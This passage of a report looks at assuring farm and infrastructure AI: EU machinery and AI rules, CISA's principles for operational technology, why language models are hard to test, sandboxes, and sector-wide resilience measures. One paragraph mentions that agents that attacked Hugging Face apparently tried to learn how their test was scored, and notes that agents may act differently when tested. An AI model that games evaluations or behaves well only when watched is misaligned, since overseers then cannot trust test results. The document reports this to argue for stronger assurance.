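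The EU Machinery Regulation will be binding when it replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. Older articles often give 14 January, which was the date before a correction listed by IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company.

Several rules in the regulation text published by the Council of the European Union would apply directly to the sprayer. An autonomous machine must work inside an enclosed, protected zone, detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it. A remote supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when this supervision is off. It must also perform its safety functions without waiting for the supervisor. Losing the network connection must not create a danger. Sprayers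 have to put the chemical on its target and prevent drift, and the manufacturer has to test this for each type of machine.

Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change as they learn. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and space and allow safety-related decisions to be recorded, with the data kept for a year. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, adds that the risk assessment has to consider the machine's later behaviour. These rules clearly fit a machine that keeps learning in the field, but they are harder to apply to one whose model learned only in the factory.

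Manufacturers have asked for more time. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argues that this revision changes far more than earlier ones. The *Joint industry position* proposes moving the cybersecurity rules to December 2027 and delaying the special approval procedures for AI by at least two years. Those procedures require an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning.

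*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the general AI Act. The European Commission now has to write them into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the manufacturer of an AI-based person detector must follow the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements but has no detailed AI standard written for machinery.

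The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety function to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This leaves out AI meant only for automation, convenience or better performance. The sprayer's person detector is therefore covered, but its weed-recognition model probably isn't. The rules on spray drift still apply to the whole machine. The definition is a sensible way to protect people in the field, but it does much less about the risk that a weed model used on thousands of farms ruins their crops, which could affect a country's food supply.

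### The agencies' principles for operational technology

In December 2025, CISA published four voluntary principles for using AI in the equipment that provides water, power and other essential services. The principles come from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

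Before installing an AI system, CISA advises, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should then test the AI on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic systems that don't serve customers, and only then in live operation. CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the network. An AI system that receives a water plant's pump readings this way can still predict a breakdown, but an attacker who takes it over can't use it to reach the pumps.

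Many operators buy equipment with AI already built in, so their contracts with suppliers also matter. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers what the AI does, whether it works without an internet connection and whether the operator can turn it off. A small water utility may have little power to demand answers from a large supplier, and the document gives it no legal help.

The agencies accept that a person can't supervise everything. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, but warn that problems can grow before an operator notices them. They therefore recommend adding safety limits, separate sensors and a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control. These protections are similar to the sprayer's monitor. The agencies give hardly any figures for how reliable the protections should be, so an operator still has to set the reliability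 targets and write the safety argument.

### Why language models are a poor fit

Language models are hard to assure because almost every step above depends on knowing what the system will receive and what it can do. The sprayer's developer can limit the wind speeds in which it operates, but a farmer can ask a chatbot anything, in any wording, and small changes in wording can change the answer. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. They can reduce the randomness, but the model could still give the same wrong dose every time.

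CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because the models tend to invent plausible falsehoods and it is hard to understand how they reach an answer. Tools that explain a model's reasoning may help, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology. In their overview, predictive models are typically used close to the machines and language models in the business offices.

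Testing gives weak guarantees here too. Suppose a farm chatbot answers 3,000 test questions without giving dangerous advice. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it gives dangerous advice less than about once in 1,000 answers, provided farmers ask the same kinds of questions. At 100,000 questions a day, that could still mean up to 100 dangerous answers daily. The company that runs the underlying model may also replace it without the chatbot's developer changing anything, and the test results may not hold for the new model.

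Testing an agent may also change how it behaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying to learn how their test was scored. If an agent can tell a test from real work, good behaviour in the test is poor evidence that it will behave well afterwards.

Some researchers have tried to write safety cases for language models anyway. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and by May 2026 one had completed both of AISI's practice attacks. An argument based on limiting the model's access lasts longer. For instance, a language model could draft the sprayer's work plan, while an ordinary program rejects any plan with an unapproved chemical, an excessive dose or a route outside the field. The safety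 case would then rest mainly on the checking program, though the model could still produce a bad plan that passes every check.

### Digital sandboxes

In 2022, researchers proposed digital sandboxes for farm AI that would combine computer simulation with real machines under close supervision. Different sandboxes could represent crops, livestock, fish farming and horticulture. Friendly hackers would try to break into the machines, and farmers and other users would take part in the trials. The researchers compare this with the containment rules for experiments on genetically modified organisms. They also want developers to share anonymised records of failed trials so that companies can learn from each other's mistakes.

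A sandbox would be a good place to run the sprayer's 3,000 tests with dummies, jam its wind sensor and cut its network connection. Testers can also use it to combine conditions that might not occur together in years of normal work, such as thick dust, a low sun and a person crouching in the crop.

A sandbox provides much less evidence about rare faults that nobody thought to test for. If five sprayers each work 300 hours in a season without a failure, those 1,500 hours rule out only a failure rate above one in 500 hours. Simulation can add millions of hours cheaply, but only of situations that its programmers knew how to represent. If they left out how wet leaves reflect a laser, the simulation won't show any scanner failures caused by those reflections.

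Slow harm and widespread harm are even harder to reproduce in tests. A system that slowly wears out the soil would look harmless after one season in a sandbox. A few test fields also can't show what happens when thousands of farms follow the same advice, overload the same repair service or receive the same faulty update. As with updates, a developer can start with a few hundred farms, preferably in different climates. These first farms carry some of the risk, so they should know they are in a trial and keep another way to do the work.

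## Keeping a whole sector working when AI fails

Even if a thousand farms each bought a self-driving sprayer with a sound safety case, all the sprayers could stop on the same morning because their supplier's login server had failed. Stopping is the safe response for each sprayer, but if they all stop during the few days when crops need treatment, the region can lose part of its harvest. A safety case deals with one kind of machine in one setting, so it doesn't normally cover what a region would do if all those machines stopped at once.

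Reliability is how rarely a system fails. RAND (2026), an American research institute, defines resilience as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover". Suppose one cold-store controller fails once in ten years but takes ten days to repair, while another fails every year for an hour. The first is more reliable. But if the store stays cold for 24 hours without cooling, only the first controller's failures spoil food.

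Several measures can make a sector more resilient. The table shows which premise of the argument for catastrophe each one mainly weakens and where it has the best record.

| Measure | Premise it mainly weakens | Best record |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency maps | Many systems fail at once | Banking |
| More than one supplier | Many systems fail at once | Aviation |
| Practised manual fallback | The sector can't do without AI | Aviation |
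| Stocks and shared spares | The loss outlasts reserves and backup | Grain reserves, nuclear power |
| Staged updates | Many systems fail at once | Software |
| Circuit breakers | One failure spreads to others | Share markets |
| Joint stress tests | The loss outlasts reserves and backup | Banking |
| Incident reports | Nobody stops the failure in time | Aviation |
| Backup foods | The shortage passes the stated threshold | Wartime food policy |

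### Mapping shared suppliers

A dependency map records which operators rely on which suppliers, models, cloud hosts and networks. Without one, a supermarket chain that buys a second ordering service as a backup may not find out that both run on the same model.

Banking has gone furthest in mapping the technology suppliers it depends on. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers and share it with regulators. In November 2025 the regulators used the registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators now oversee all 19 directly. This is good evidence that a sector can map its suppliers, but it is too early to say whether doing so has prevented any outages.

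Farming has no comparable register. Asking every farm would be slow and expensive. But if the few companies that make milking robots each reported how many farms they supply and which cloud host they use, a regulator could work out which hosts most robotic dairies depend on. The regulator would have to protect this information, because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

AI suppliers in the United States have a similar gap. *The Invisible Backbone*, an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the government has not designated AI as a critical sector, so it has no asset maps or formal channels for sharing information.

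The Hindustan Times opinion article *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* suggests using the most capable AI models to search for weak points like the router involved in the FAA's nationwide stop in November 2026. That may well be worth trying, but a model can only analyse connections and defects that somebody has recorded. The technician who installed that router didn't know about the defect in the main fibre-optic line, so the defect might not have been recorded.

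### A cold-store network with two suppliers

Suppose a company has 100 cold stores, all with controllers from one supplier. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that stops every controller of that make for long enough to spoil the food. The company then moves half its stores to a second supplier, whose controllers have the same chance of such a fault.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers, unrelated faults | Two suppliers, a fifth of faults shared |
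|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing all 100 stores | 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Yearly chance of losing at least 50 stores | 1% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Average number of stores lost per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the two suppliers' faults are unrelated, the chance of losing all the stores in one year falls to a hundredth of what it was. The chance of losing at least half the stores doubles, because either supplier can now fail. The average loss stays the same.

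In the last column, a fifth of the faults come from something both suppliers rely on, such as a cloud host, so the chance of a total loss is about a fifth of what it was with one supplier. The shared weakness can also come from the customer. French authorities named equipment from two makers in their alert about the refrigeration attacks, and buying both makes gives little protection if technicians install them with the same weak password.

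The location of each make of controller also matters. If all the northern stores use one make, a single fault can stop all cold storage in the north. Mixing the makes in every district leaves a working store near each failed one, and lorries may be able to move some of the food there.

Aircraft makers have long used this kind of diversity. The flight controls of the Airbus A320 run on two types of computer, which have different processors and were programmed by different teams. The excellent safety record of airliners can't show how much the different computers help, because training, maintenance and accident investigation also contribute to it.

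### Practising without the AI

A manual fallback works only if people can still do the job. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well airline pilots keep their manual flying skills by having 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots were rusty at handling the controls and reading the instruments, but they mostly managed. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If other operators are similar, a water utility that only practises opening valves by hand may be neglecting the harder task of working out which valves to open.

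Practice can be fairly cheap when operators share the cost. In the earlier example of 60 dairies whose robots all stop, the region needs 180 portable milking units and 240 people to run them. If a unit costs €3,000 and lasts ten years, each farm pays €900 a year for equipment. Paying 240 people €200 each for one day's practice a year adds €800 per farm. It is harder to find 240 people who can leave their other work on the day the robots fail.

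The operators of American nuclear power stations share backup equipment in a similar way. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, they bought portable pumps and generators and set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more to any station within 24 hours. Two depots may be enough because several stations are unlikely to need help on the same day. A depot for dairies would need far more equipment because it would mainly have to cover a fault that stops every robot at once.

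Some AI failures may never be repaired. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, expects a correction in the AI market at some point, which could make a supplier's product unavailable overnight. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, advises operators to ask suppliers for continuity commitments and to keep the ability to work by hand or with older systems. The ability to work without the product is the better protection, because a bankrupt supplier may be unable to keep its commitments.

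### Stocks

Suppose keeping grain in reserve costs $30 a tonne per year, including spoilage and interest. A reserve of 300 million tonnes, enough to replace a tenth of the world's cereal harvest, would then cost $9 billion a year to maintain, or a little over $1 per person. Buying the grain would cost $75 billion at $250 a tonne, and buying it quickly would drive up food prices.

Food stocks can also calm a market without being released. In May 2008, after rice prices had more than doubled, Japan said it was prepared to export rice from its reserves. Prices soon began to fall, although Japan exported hardly any of it. New harvests were also arriving, so the announcement probably explains only part of the fall. A reserve that a government would refuse to share might reassure its own citizens but do nothing for importers.

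### Staged updates and circuit breakers

If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty July 2024 update to 1 percent of its customers' computers and then waited, about 85,000 machines might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The main drawback of such a staged release is delay. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, a press release from an American business group that the food and agriculture sector joined in November 2026, says careful testing and staged releases are especially important now because companies are upgrading so many systems.

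A staged release doesn't catch every fault. The defect behind Microsoft's outage stayed hidden for more than three months, far longer than suppliers would normally wait between stages. Suppliers therefore also need a quick way to return machines to the previous version.

Circuit breakers in share markets halt trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to check what is happening. American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, and trading resumed every time without a repeat of the 2010 flash crash. But a badly designed breaker can cause panic selling. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors rushed to sell before it could close the market.

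Food companies could put similar limits on automatic orders. In the earlier milk example, a 10 percent rise in sales led a depot to order 260 cartons from the dairy instead of 100. A rule that holds any order above 150 cartons until a person approves it would have stopped that jump. It would also delay some correct orders, such as those placed before a storm, so the company would need somebody on duty to approve them.

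### Stress tests and incident reports

In a bank stress test, regulators describe an imaginary crisis and calculate whether each bank would survive it. In 2009, American regulators tested 19 large banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The test helped restore confidence in the banks, partly because the regulators published the results and the government was ready to provide the money.

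European regulators ran a less convincing stress test in July 2010. Of 91 banks, 84 passed, including the two largest in Ireland, and four months later Ireland needed an international bailout. A useful stress test therefore requires a good scenario and a regulator willing to let important companies fail the test.

An agriculture ministry could ask dairies, hauliers and supermarkets how they would get through three days without the largest maker of milking robots. It would learn most by comparing their answers, because several plans might rely on the same technicians, tankers or portable generators. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for similar tests of the infrastructure behind AI, to check that one component's failure doesn't cause a system-wide outage. Kolasky also co-wrote the Carnegie paper on AI in American infrastructure.

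Operators can also learn from each other's near misses if they hear about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew and air traffic control had interpreted a landing clearance differently. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

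The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. NASA runs it and can't fine pilots or take away their licences, so pilots have less reason to stay silent. The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how often each error occurs, but they can reveal a hazard that several airlines have met separately. For AI failures on farms, the most useful details to report would be what went wrong, which product was involved, how many farms were affected and how long the repair took.

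Staff can only report faults they notice. Lee writes that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring of their equipment detected and contained ransomware attacks in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Lee's company, Dragos, sells such monitoring, and its customers may be better prepared in other ways, so the monitoring probably explains only part of the difference.

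### Backup foods

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit research group, studies what people could eat if a disaster destroyed far more food than the world has in store. Options include seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. ALLFED researchers have estimated that if factories for the bacterial protein were built around the clock, they could meet about a tenth of the world's protein needs after roughly a year.

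These factories would help most if the harvest failed while industry kept running, for example after a volcanic eruption dimmed the sun. They need electricity, gas and steel, so they would help little in the worldwide loss of industry described earlier. Simpler measures would be more useful then, such as eating grain normally fed to animals, or gathering seaweed by boat if there is fuel.

Some of the best-tested measures are simple. In 1942 Britain required millers to keep 85 percent of the wheat grain in bread flour instead of about 73 percent, which produced roughly 16 percent more flour from the same wheat. The bread was greyer and unpopular, but the country needed no new crop or factory to make it. No country is known to have expanded production of any of the newer foods in an emergency, so estimates of their likely contribution rest mostly on models and small trials. Building pilot plants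 and writing emergency plans would cost far less than storing a year's food, but the plans would not provide food in the first months of an emergency.

### What the law covers

Laws on critical infrastructure treat food unevenly, and farms are often outside them.

| Rule or framework | Part of the food system covered | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's critical-infrastructure list | None | Main duties start in December 2027 |
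| EU NIS2 directive | Wholesalers and industrial food producers, mostly medium-sized or larger | Binding through national laws |
| EU critical-entities directive | Large producers and wholesalers that governments designate | Binding through national laws |
| US Homeland Security AI framework | Food and agriculture, as one of 16 critical sectors | Voluntary |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | Not specified | Planned voluntary guidance |
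| Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act | The whole American sector | Bill reintroduced in 2025 |

The EU AI Act places its main safety duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* quotes the relevant list, which covers safety-critical AI in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heat and electricity. A model that controls a city's water pressure could therefore be high-risk, but this list would not cover one that sets the fertiliser dose for half a country's wheat.

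*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could install a control system in November 2027 and keep using the same design for years without meeting the new requirements, so it would have a reason to avoid major improvements.

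The Omnibus narrows the definition of safety-related AI but still covers systems whose failure would endanger health or safety. Software that adjusts a water utility's pumps to save electricity could still count as safety-related if an error might leave a hospital without water.

Two EU directives from 2022 cover parts of the food system. NIS2 requires companies to manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, to plan how they would keep working, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The critical-entities directive gave governments until July 2026 to identify essential companies, which must then prepare for hazards ranging from floods to sabotage. Most farms and butchers are outside both directives. NIS2 also deals with the security of networks and data, so a model that gives thousands of farmers bad advice would not normally trigger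 a report if its servers were working.

The American framework dates from November 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security described what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to reduce risk. It was voluntary, and no law requires a food company to follow it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the work, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory boards, including the one that had helped to write the framework. Some people still use it as a reference, as in *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a September 2026 commentary in SC Media.

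The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing newer guidance. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a document that would help operators tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. These needs include predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, which means that a system loses its functions gradually instead of all at once. For example, a cold-store program that loses its price forecast could stop scheduling its cooling around electricity prices but still keep the food cold. The note doesn't mention food or farming, although the planned profile is meant to cover all critical sectors.

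The Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act would require the US Department of Agriculture to study cyber threats to the sector every two years and to hold yearly crisis exercises with other agencies. The exercises would be a form of joint stress test for the American food sector, but the bill would not set security standards for farm AI. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, has asked for much more. Its November 2026 paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, makes 18 recommendations after discussions with nearly 70 participants and calls for making the resilience of operational technology a central aim of American AI security policy.

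None of these measures requires a supplier of farm AI to report how much land is farmed on its advice, or to show how its customers would manage without it. Bank regulators have begun to ask equivalent questions about cloud companies.

### Who should pay?

The strongest objection to this backup is that it costs money every year and may never be needed. In the cold-store example, suppose each store holds €2 million of food and is 80 percent full, and a second supplier costs the company an extra €1 million a year. With one supplier, the expected loss is 1 percent of €200 million, or €2 million a year. With two suppliers that share a fifth of their faults, the expected loss falls to about €1.6 million, because when only half the network fails, the working stores have room for a quarter of the food from the others. The company would pay €1 million a year to save €0.4 million, so the owner has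 good reason to refuse.

But the owner doesn't bear the full loss. Suppose that losing all 100 stores would also cost shoppers, farmers and hospitals €500 million, while losing half would cost them little. The second supplier then saves them about €4 million a year on average. Spending €1 million therefore gains society as a whole €4.4 million, but most of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying. This matters in many sectors because private companies make up 80 percent of the owners and operators of American critical infrastructure, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*.

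PCAST (2024), a council of scientific advisers to the American president, recommended pressing company boards to spend more time and money on resilience. It also wanted the federal government to work with the local commissions that oversee water and electricity companies, so that the necessary investments go ahead. This approach suits utilities better than dairies or supermarkets, which could lose customers if they raised prices and their competitors did not.

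A rule that applies to every competitor avoids that problem. Switzerland requires importers of certain staple foods, such as rice, sugar and cooking oil, to hold several months' supply, and consumers pay for these stocks through slightly higher prices. Estimates of the cost, including fuel and medicine stocks, have been around 10 to 15 francs per person per year. Finland pays for its emergency reserves through a levy on energy. Both countries are rich, and a poorer one would find this harder. If backup raised food prices by 1 percent, a household that spends half its income on food would lose 0.5 percent of its income every year, so paying through general taxes may be fairer.

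Small operators may need direct help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project due to finish on 10 December 2026, focuses on essential services that can't afford strong cyber defences. One of its contributors expects solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. For a small water utility, that could mean a hand-operated valve or a larger tank.

Resilience could also pay for itself at the national level. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should judge AI by its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 3 percent a year from AI but loses 1 percent to failures. A second country spends part of its gain on resilience, so it gains only 2.7 percent but loses 0.3 percent. If the two economies started out equal, the second would be about 8 percent larger after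 20 years. Jackson's argument rests on scenarios, and nobody has measured how much resilience spending reduces losses from AI.

Pendleton and colleagues address their proposals to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations. They think the current investment boom is strong enough to pay for resilience, but that this opportunity won't last. Acting later can also cost more. A dairy that keeps its old milking parlour when it installs robots pays for floor space and some maintenance, but one that sells the parlour and needs a fallback five years later has to buy new equipment.
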